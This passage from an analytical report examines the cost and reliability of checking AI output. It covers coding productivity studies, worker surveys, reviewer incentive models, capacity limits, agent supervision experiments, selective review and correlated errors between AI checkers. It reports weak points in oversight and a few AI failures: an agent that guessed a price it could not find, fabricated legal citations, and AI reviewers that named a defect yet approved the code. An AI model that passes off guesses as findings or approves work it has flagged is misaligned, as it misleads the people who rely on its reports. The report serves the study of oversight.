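| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +29% |

The time in review comes from task-tracking software and includes waiting, so a pull request that sits for four days and takes someone twenty minutes to read counts as four days. Delay matters, but a firm can't subtract it from the hours that AI saves. The increase in unreviewed merges also means that some of the time saved on checking came from skipping it.

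Faros AI also says that incidents per pull request (failures in software that customers are using) more than tripled. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 58% and merged pull requests per developer by 16%, which would mean a rise of about 36% in incidents per pull request if teams stayed the same size. The numbers presumably come from different sets of teams. The two figures for bugs, however, roughly agree.

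The method has other weaknesses. A team's quarters of high AI use will mostly be its latest ones, so anything else that changed over the two years can look like an effect of AI. Faros AI published only statistically significant results, which leaves out measures that didn't change. Its figures also vary a lot between editions. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes the 2025 edition, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and had 91% longer reviews but only 9% more bugs. Faros AI suggests that merging has slowed because reviewers can't keep up, but the two editions cover different companies.

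Open-source projects give a more mixed result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public projects for AI research and development, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor nearly tripled between early 2024 and mid-2026. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, though this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, who presumably run many agents at once. Reviewers' comments fell to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests with signs of AI and 46% on the rest.

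Reviewers can also miss problems that only make later work harder. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor gained speed only in the first two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites later research on coding agents with similar results, and another study in which a project's most experienced developers did most of the extra repairs. Someone who compares output before and after adoption might miss this extra work, because the ones doing it aren't the ones who saved time.

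Code volume is a poor measure of how much time AI saves before checking is subtracted. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have made researchers there more than twice as productive. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

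The company study deserves more weight than the Faros AI report because it compares developers with themselves and accounts for trends that affected everyone. It makes a net gain at that company likely, but the size of that gain is unknown because nobody recorded how much time reviewers spent. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), an industry survey, is consistent with either account, since it links AI to faster but less stable software delivery.

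### What workers say about checking

Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* compiles surveys in which several software companies asked office workers how much time they lose to checking AI. Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, estimates that correcting, clarifying and rewriting poor output takes up 37% of the time AI saves. By this estimate, a worker who saves ten hours keeps a little over six.

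Foxit, which sells document software, found almost no net saving. Executives believed that AI saved them 4.6 hours a week but said they spent 4 hours and 20 minutes validating its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. Other users reported saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours and 50 minutes on validation, a net loss of 14 minutes. In a poll by Insightsoftware, another software company, most people said AI saved them between one and five hours a week. A fifth said they frequently had extra work because they had to check its output, and 63% said they sometimes did. *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'* (Hale, 2026) describes the same complaint, that workers deliver faster with AI but then have to clean up its output.

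In a survey of finance professionals by the accounting-software company Sage, nearly half (48%) said they spent at least 15 hours a week on verification, and 19% said they spent more than 30. Not all of this time can be attributed to AI, because finance staff reconciled accounts and checked invoices before they had it, and few people would keep using a tool that saved five hours but took 15 to check. More relevantly, 22% said that working out how a model had reached its conclusions, so that they could explain them to others, took up more than half of the productivity gain they had expected. Even this result compares AI with what people expected of it, not with the same work done by hand.

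All these companies sell products to the businesses they surveyed, and a vendor whose product makes AI output easier to trust has a reason to publicise the burden of checking. But a neutral sponsor would have the same problems with self-reports. A worker who says that AI saves four hours a week may already have subtracted the time spent checking. In that case Foxit subtracts it again, and the true net saving is the full four hours.

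Workers also misjudge how much time they save. METR's developers were off by about 39 percentage points when they estimated the time saved on work they had just finished, so a survey can't reliably distinguish a gain of 16 minutes a week from a loss of 14. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap may exist because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a low-priority dashboard. Seven people claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could examine the work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

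Workers can't report the extra work that their use of AI creates for somebody else. BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab polled 1,150 American employees in 2025, and 40% said they had received "workslop" in the previous month, meaning AI content that looks finished but is of little use. About 18% of it went from staff to their managers. The senders may honestly have reported that AI saved them a lot of time.

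There is less evidence for lawyers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi and Schwarcz in which law students were given AI for an exam, and it helped the weaker students most. But an exam doesn't show how long a practising lawyer needs to confirm that every case in a brief exists, or what happens if nobody does. Fabricated citations, such as those in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, show that some errors go uncaught, but not how often this happens.

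### Gross saving, checking and net result

"Not measured" in the table means that a study gives no usable figure. The trials usually report the net result, while the company records and surveys either cover only one of time saved and time spent checking or rely on workers' estimates for both.

| Evidence | Gross saving | Checking cost | Net result | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, early 2025 (Becker and colleagues) | None; about 8% slower before checking | About 11% of the time the work takes by hand; colleagues' review not measured | 19% slower on the typical issue | Not measured after merging |
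| Developers, late 2025 (METR) | Not measured | Not measured separately | 4% to 18% faster, but possibly no gain | Not measured |
| Customer support (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Not measured | Included in chat time | 15% more problems resolved per hour | No significant change on average |
| Alibaba support (Ni and colleagues) | Not measured | Included in chat time | Faster chats | Repeat contacts unchanged on average, higher for the best agents |
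| One software company (He and colleagues) | Output up by 50% to 100% | Twice as many pull requests per reviewer; hours not measured | Probably positive, size unknown | Undone changes and later fixes flat |
| Many software teams (Faros AI) | 34% more tasks per developer | Median time in review up 442%, including waiting | Unknown | Bugs per pull request up 29% |
| Office workers (Workday) | 10 hours, as an example | 3.7 hours | 6.3 hours | Not measured |
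| Executives (Foxit) | 4 h 36 min a week | 4 h 20 min | 16 minutes gained | Not measured |
| Other users (Foxit) | 3 h 36 min a week | 3 h 50 min | 14 minutes lost | Not measured |
| Finance staff (Sage) | Not measured | 15 hours a week or more for 48%, including checks unrelated to AI | Unknown | Not measured |
| Practising lawyers | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown | Individual court cases only |

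## What does it cost to keep a human reviewer attentive?

A firm can easily measure how many hours its staff spend reviewing AI output, but not how many errors they catch. Suppose checking a brief takes 28 minutes, as in Lijo's example, and the reviewer earns $60 an hour, so each check costs $28. If one brief in ten contains an error and the reviewer always finds it, the firm pays $280 per error caught. If the reviewer finds only half the errors, the hourly pay is the same but each error caught costs $560. If a better AI model makes an error in only one brief in a hundred, the cost per error caught rises to $2,800 even with a perfect reviewer, who has to stay attentive through 99 sound briefs for every faulty one.

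### Why rarer errors make attention more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that the more reliable an AI system is, the more a firm has to pay people to check it carefully. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI makes an error with probability $p$, and the reviewer chooses an effort level $e$ that the firm can't see. More effort catches a larger share of the errors, $q(e)$, but it is tiring. The reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong and cares only about pay and effort. The firm bases pay on whether the finished work is correct, which happens with probability

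$$1 - p\,(1 - q(e))$$

When $p$ is small, this is close to 1 whatever the reviewer does, so effort hardly affects pay.

Suppose a careful check catches every error, and a reviewer would want at least $5 to do one. The firm pays a bonus for each item that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus from 90% to 100%, so the bonus has to be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $500. A careful reviewer earns the bonus on every item, so the firm pays $500 per item for $5 worth of effort.

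Yin and colleagues show that under simple bonuses like this one, the payment rises at least in proportion to $1/p$. More elaborate rules, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy, may slow the rise but can't stop it. Random spot checks of the finished work don't help, because a reviewer who reads nothing will still pass 99% of the checks.

If an escaped error costs the firm $20,000, its costs per item are:

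| AI error rate | With careful review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $2,000 |
| 1% | $500 | $200 |

A firm with the better AI should skip review and accept an average loss of $200 per item. Using the worse AI with careful review would be better still, at $50 per item. A firm could therefore rationally choose no review or a less reliable system, two of the options that Knowledge at Wharton lists.

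The example depends on the rule that pay can't fall below zero. If the firm could fine a reviewer $500 for each missed error, a wage of $5 per item would be enough, but few people would accept that job. Salaried reviewers can lose their jobs over a bad mistake, which works a little like a fine. The model also leaves out professional pride and norms, so it can't establish the claim in Knowledge at Wharton's summary that professional norms alone won't sustain attention.

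Bastani and Cachon recommend AI systems with predictable weaknesses. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of items, but all its errors fall within a known tenth of them. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so the firm can pay $50 for each of those items and leave the rest unreviewed. That averages $5 per item across all items, instead of $500.

Some experiments suggest that people try less when AI is good. In one by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, described in an account quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), 181 recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that people put in less effort when the AI seemed confident. That may be sensible, since a confident prediction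 is less likely to need correcting.

However, people in the same study gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a similar problem among hundreds of radiologists. The AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them, yet those who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't. Paying reviewers like these to try harder might not help, because they were already attentive but combined the AI's predictions badly with their own judgement.

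People may also slack off because they think the AI is better than it is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited effort among projects. If workers overrate the AI, they can withdraw so much effort that a more capable system lowers total output. In that case the firm needs to correct their beliefs, which is probably cheaper than a $500 bonus.

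### When there is more to review than time to review it

Even a well-motivated reviewer has a limited number of hours. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

$$V \times L \le C$$

where $V$ is the number of outputs to review in a period, $L$ is the time each one needs and $C$ is the reviewer time available.

Suppose four reviewers each have 30 hours a week for checking, or 7,200 minutes in total. Their colleagues write 240 briefs a week by hand, and each takes 28 minutes to check, so the reviewers need 6,720 minutes and can keep up. If AI then triples output to 720 briefs, checking them all properly takes 20,160 minutes, and the team has 36% of the time it needs. It can check 257 briefs properly and pass the other 463 unread, or spend only ten minutes on each.

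If one brief in ten has an error and a proper check catches 80% of errors, the team used to catch about 19 errors a week and miss five. If it now checks 257 briefs properly, it will catch about 21 and miss 51. Missed errors have risen tenfold, but a manager who counts only the errors caught will see almost no change.

This can lead to *nominal oversight*, in which reviewers are formally in place but have too little time, skill or authority to change results. Naito argues that oversight becomes nominal when the work persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity.

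The firm in this example could avoid running out of reviewer time by having its writers check each other's briefs. Writing 240 briefs by hand took 360 hours a week. Generating 720 AI drafts and reading each one once takes 72 hours, at six minutes per draft. That frees 288 hours, and the extra checking needs only 216, so the firm can triple its output, review everything properly and still have 72 hours left over. It runs out of reviewer time only if it has already used the saved hours for something else, or if the writers aren't qualified to check.

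Naito focuses mainly on institutions that can't control how much work arrives, such as courts, scientific journals and patent offices. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the workload keeps growing, hiring only delays the overload. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years.

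Naito describes the capacity condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis. $L$ is the hardest number to estimate, because reviewers can always go faster by being less careful. The best evidence on how much this worsens their reviews comes from patent examiners who were not checking AI output.

### What patent examiners did with less time

US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017). Much of the job is searching for *prior art*, meaning earlier patents and publications that might show the invention isn't new. Each promotion cuts the time an examiner gets per application by roughly 10 to 15%, so the most senior examiners in the study had about half as long as the most junior.

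In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman tracked individual examiners through these promotions, using data on 1.4 million applications. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Experience doesn't easily explain this, because promotions don't come with every extra year on the job. Examiners also receive applications more or less at random within their technical field, so promoted examiners weren't simply getting better applications.

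Promoted examiners may well work faster, and Frakes and Wasserman accept that some cut in examiners' time is reasonable. But they argue that the actual cuts are too steep, which fits the drop in validity.

The office presumes that an application meets the requirements unless the examiner shows otherwise, so an examiner who runs out of time tends to approve it. Most AI drafts likewise go through if the reviewer finds nothing wrong. Time pressure should therefore produce too many approvals rather than a random mix of errors.

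Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, reports Frakes and Wasserman's estimate that doubling patent examination time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in legal and application costs. A critic quoted in IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) objected that examiners can't always find the best prior art, however long they look. If so, the saving would be smaller. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that courts should do the careful checking, because so few patents are litigated or licensed. A firm could make a similar case for checking only the AI output that someone later relies on, provided errors do no damage before then.

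### How well people supervise AI agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants supervised or checked Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser and logs its steps.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Ordering a pizza went wrong in one of nine completed attempts and collecting recipes in five of ten. Working out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

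The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a text summary that linked claims to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The table covers only the cases where the agent's answer was wrong. The last column is the average time divided by the share of these cases that people judged correctly.

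| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7.1 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 4.9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 9.0 minutes | 14 minutes |

Participants caught the most errors with the specification, but with the text summary they spent less time per error caught. A firm would prefer the specification only if catching the extra errors is worth the extra time. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs and participants were thinking aloud.

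Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an improved specification into the agent's log and tested it against the ordinary log. Accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% without it, and the average time fell from 233 seconds to 221. With 12 people, both differences could easily be due to chance. When participants accepted a bad answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the ordinary log. Researchers had prepared the highlights and checklists by hand, following the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement could have a green tick even though the agent had got it wrong.

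*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people on six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks and code that visibly failed an automatic check for another two. For the remaining two, the code passed the check but had a silent defect, such as a billing function that ignored refunds. The instructions warned participants that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

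Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. Across all these tasks, they spent about 20 minutes for each defect fixed, so an employer who allowed 10.8 minutes per fix would be short by almost half.

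Participants checked something beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, so few of these failures came from doing nothing. But often they only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, which rarely revealed the defect. In 35 cases they produced evidence that did reveal it, but they misread that evidence in five of them. If attention had been measured in minutes or clicks, much of this useless checking would have looked like diligence.

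Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. So a firm has to maintain its reviewers' skill at the underlying work, and this may get harder as AI improves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work through themselves to stay equally skilled:

$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}$$

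Here $\pi$ is the AI's failure rate, $\varphi$ is how fast people learn from handling its failures, and $\gamma$ is how fast skill fades without practice. If $\varphi$ and $\gamma$ are equal and the AI fails in 10% of cases, people have to work through 91% of cases themselves. At a 1% failure rate, they have to work through 99%, which would cancel nearly all the time saved.

These numbers are so high because the formula assumes that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. *The Institutional Window* also gives a version without this assumption. If a correct case teaches half as much as a failure, the shares fall to about 65% and 66%, so greater reliability makes almost no difference. Firms probably need to pay for some practice, but they can't use the formula to work out how much without good estimates of how people learn and forget.

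Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This doesn't mean that review usually makes things worse, because the better of the two may be the person. If the person is right 80% of the time, the AI 70% and the pair 78%, the pair is less accurate than the person, but review has cut the AI's errors by more than a quarter. With the person at 70% and the AI at 80%, the same pair would be more accurate than the person but less accurate than the AI. The average still suggests that a firm should test whether its reviewers improve on the AI before paying for them.

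### Would better-designed review work?

These results may show only that badly designed review fails. The people who missed silent defects would have earned nothing extra for finding them, and one participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. A firm could pay reviewers for the defects they find, plant errors to keep them alert, or have them record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

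Paying reviewers only for the errors they catch removes much of the contracting paradox. In the earlier example, the firm paid $500 for every correct item, including the 99% that the AI had got right by itself. If it pays $500 only when the reviewer finds a real error, a careful reviewer earns this once per hundred items, or $5 per item on average. The firm has to confirm that each catch is real, but this only means checking the items the reviewer changed. The main drawback is that the reviewer's income becomes less predictable as errors get rarer, and most people would want higher average pay to accept that.

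Planted errors make reviewers' bonus income steadier. Yin and colleagues propose that the firm insert errors into a fixed share of items and pay a bonus for each one corrected. With planted errors in 5% of items, a bonus of $100 again averages $5 per item, however reliable the AI is. The firm also has to pay for making the errors and for the time reviewers spend on them. The scheme requires that reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. They tested it only in simulations, where reviewers respond to bonuses exactly as their model assumes.

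Planted errors also let a firm measure what share of errors its reviewers miss. Ghanem (2026) warns in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that this measurement can be too low, because a checker may share the blind spots of whoever made the mistake. If reviewers miss 20% of planted errors but 40% of the AI's own, the firm will underestimate the number of AI errors that get through by half.

Some evidence suggests that feedback on missed errors helps. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants did extra checks about as often as before, but they chose more relevant checks and interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and nearly half of the defects still went unfixed.

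Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this is typical, planting an error in one item out of twenty would be far too infrequent to keep reviewers alert. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

Another method is to have reviewers judge first because, as Ghanem points out, someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. But forming a view usually means doing the task. For Lijo's brief, that takes 90 minutes, and the reviewer still has to get the AI draft and compare the two, so the AI saves no time. The method is more practical when the judgement is quick, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. Even then, the AI is a second opinion, which may prevent errors but doesn't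 save the radiologist any time.

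## Can oversight be made cheaper without missing more errors?

Better pay and planted errors may make reviewers more careful, but somebody still has to look at every item. To save more, a firm can leave some items unread, give part of the checking to software, or reorganise the work so that it needs fewer or shorter checks. Any of these will cut costs, but few studies have tested with real reviewers whether more errors go undetected.

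### Sending only some of the work to a person

In *selective review*, a person checks only some of an AI system's output, chosen by risk or by the system's stated confidence. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a method from the data company Scale AI, calculates how much of the output a firm has to review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried it on audits of patient records. An AI agent gets a question, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, applies the medical standard and answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", with its confidence as a percentage.

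The firm then picks a threshold. It accepts verdicts with at least that much confidence and sends the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

where $c$ is the share of verdicts the firm accepts unread, $a$ is the accuracy of those verdicts, and $a_h$ is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The average cost per case is

$$C = k_m + k_h(1-c)$$

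where $k_m$ is the cost of running the agent and $k_h$ is the cost of a review. READY tries the possible thresholds on half of the cases and picks the cheapest one that beats the target by five percentage points. It then tests that threshold on the other half. The system qualifies only if the result is good enough to give 95% confidence that reliability meets the target. This second test is strict. Without the five-point margin, only 46% of the chosen thresholds passed it, compared with 95% with the margin.

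Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on 750 cases. Without review, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, Sonnet 5 needed human review of 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. When one correct and one wrong verdict are picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct one about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 60%. Neither is a very good guide, since random confidence scores would give 50%.

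| System | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed, 71% target | 76% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 12.5% (did not qualify) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 22.7% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 33.9% | 61.1% |

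The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is half a point at a target of 71% and almost 18 points at 80%. The gap varies partly because AI systems tend to repeat a few confidence values, so the threshold can only move in jumps. Qwen's confidence was a better guide than MiniMax's, but at 76% Qwen needed almost twice as much review because its nearest usable threshold was far stricter than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values and ended up sending everything to a person. A firm choosing between two systems should therefore compare them at several targets.

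A target of 76% is modest. It allows almost one audit in four to be wrong, and three of the systems came within half a point of it with no review. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a person. This result reflects the reviewers' accuracy more than the AI's, because Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases end up right. No threshold can therefore push reliability above 90%, and with the five-point margin, a target of 85% already requires 90%.

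Nobody reviewed the cases, so the 90% is only an assumption, and a demanding one. The published results imply that 111 of the 375 cases in the second half were marked for review with Sonnet 5, and that it had got about 50 of those wrong. To bring the 111 up to 90%, clinicians would have to correct 39 of the 50 errors, or 78%, without changing any right answers to wrong ones. People supervising a web-browsing agent recognised at most 65% of its wrong answers. If only 80% of reviewed cases end up right, the share that needs review rises to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 68.8% for GPT-5.4.

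### Does selective review miss more errors?

It misses more than full review does, even on these generous assumptions. The same 375 cases give roughly these totals for Sonnet 5:

| Policy | Cases reviewed | Wrong verdicts left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 93 |
| Selective review | 111 | 54 |
| Full review | 375 | 38 |

Selective review removes about 70% of the errors that full review would remove, with 30% of the reviews. The 111 lowest-confidence cases contained just over half of all the errors, while a random 111 would have contained about 30%. So a firm that can't review every case would catch many more errors by reviewing the lowest-confidence cases than by reviewing a random sample of the same size. But a firm that already reviews every case would let 16 more errors through if it switched to selective review.

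The cost saving may also be smaller than 70%. The formula uses the same price for every review, but cases that an AI system is unsure about are probably harder for people too. If they take twice as long as the average case, reviewing 30% of cases takes about 59% of the time that full review would.

A firm can choose what to review by the AI's verdict as well as by its stated confidence. Chatrath and colleagues also tried sending every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician and applying the confidence threshold only to yes and no verdicts. They expected this to waste reviewers' time, but it sent 48.9% of cases to review, averaged over all systems and targets, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. "Indeterminate" verdicts were right only 49% of the time, while yes and no verdicts were right 76% of the time. A firm that knows where its AI is weak can use that knowledge to choose what to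 review, and Bastani and Cachon recommend this kind of predictable weakness.

A right verdict can also come from a bad process, such as one that skips a required step. About 22% of the runs had a serious defect of this kind. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the average share sent to review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

Ahuja tested selective review on six kinds of document work in financial firms, with four AI models, and measured how much of the output a person has to read to keep remaining errors below 1%. With a plain tool, the share was 100%. It fell to 49% when the tool had to cite its source for each item, state its confidence and decline questions that the document couldn't answer.

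The 100% arises mostly because Ahuja let reviewers choose what to read only by stated confidence, so they had to read everything from a tool that came without it. A real firm would soon notice that the models extracted fixed fields without a single error but got only 80% of account reconciliations right, and would spend less time checking the fields. The saving from stated confidence is therefore probably smaller than 51 points. The 1% limit also failed to hold in 3 of the 20 configurations when Ahuja applied the chosen threshold to new cases. For summaries of long filings, stated confidence was almost useless, scoring 52% on the measure where Sonnet 5 scored 68%.

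Most of Ahuja's documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, and the sample was small. Any firm would also face the cost of assembling a set of cases with known answers, which it needs to choose a threshold. One of Ahuja's answer keys was wrong, so two models were marked down for a correct answer and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake. All the automatic checks passed, and the error was found only because a result looked implausible.

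### Can one AI system check another?

Ahuja also had the tool reread its own output against the source and correct it. This cut the share for human review from 49% to 44%, but accuracy stayed at 94.8%. Each task took 22 seconds, compared with 12 without the second pass and 10 for the plain tool, though the extra ten seconds of computing probably cost much less than the human time saved. The error limit failed in 4 of 20 configurations with the second pass and in 3 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Ahuja nevertheless concludes that only the self-verifying version breaks the limit. Overall, the second pass seems to have achieved very little.

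Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that an AI checker may share the AI worker's blind spots. Suppose an AI model writing a brief takes a company's revenue from the wrong column of a table. If the same model checks the brief, it will probably read the table the same way and approve the figure. A model from another developer may do the same, because it learned from much of the same text by similar methods.

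*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

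Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern in more recent models. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

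$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For these three, that is $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.56)$, or 1.4. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. With unrelated errors it would have been right about 98% of the time.

At this correlation, when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time. If one AI system made 8 mistakes in 100 and another checked its work, nearly 5 would get through, compared with fewer than one if their errors were unrelated. The 60% figure is probably somewhat too high, because in some of the "shared errors" the judges may have been right and the reference answer wrong. This would matter most for the best judges, which make few real errors.

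Hossain and colleagues got more independent opinions by adding weaker models with freely available weights, whose errors had little in common with those of the best models. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three best models on their own. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, to see whether a different kind of judge would help. The two kinds made mistakes on the same cases, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other gained little.

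A checker from another model family still seems better than no second model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it resembled what they would have written, and checking helped most when the checker came from a different family. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps partly because they already do so while working. Signs of self-checking appeared in 96% of the answers from one model family.

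The checker also has to be good enough. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) let two coding models review and revise each other's drafts as well as their own:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

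Claude was the stronger writer. Its drafts ended up worse when GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, reviewed them than when they had no review. GPT-5.5's drafts improved almost as much when it reviewed them itself as when Claude did. In this comparison, the reviewer's skill and the number of errors left to find seem to matter more than whether the reviewer is independent of the writer. A firm that already uses the best model for the work may have no equally good second model to check the first model's output.

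Several cheap checks can catch more errors than one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that had written the code and text found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by the second model, so the gain may have come from the second model's skill. Even the best pair of reviews missed more than 40% of the errors. Song also had to discard one set of same-model records because they couldn't be confirmed as unedited model output, and couldn't verify the other same-model records either.

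AI reviewers sometimes find a problem and approve the work anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave Claude 5.5 models computer code that looked right but was wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific concern about how the code worked but still passed it. In another 106, it raised no concern. A firm that looks only at the verdict will miss such concerns. It could have a person read the comments too, though this would use up some of the time saved.

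Rejections were more useful. Of the 232 reviews that rejected the code, 216 included a reproduction, meaning a specific input with its result or a command that the reviewer had run. A programmer can rerun that in about a minute and confirm the error without having to trust the AI reviewer. AI checkers are therefore better used to find errors than to approve code, since a person can't confirm from an approval that there are no errors.

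### Why mathematics is cheaper to check

Ordinary software can also check AI's work without relying on AI judgement. The clearest example is a *proof checker* such as Lean. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof looks or what data the author was trained on, so the checker can't miss an error for the same reasons the author did.

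This makes a large difference when an AI system has to try many times. Suppose it gets a problem right with probability $s$ on each attempt. A checker accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. If the system keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{s\,t}{s\,t + (1-s)\,f}$$

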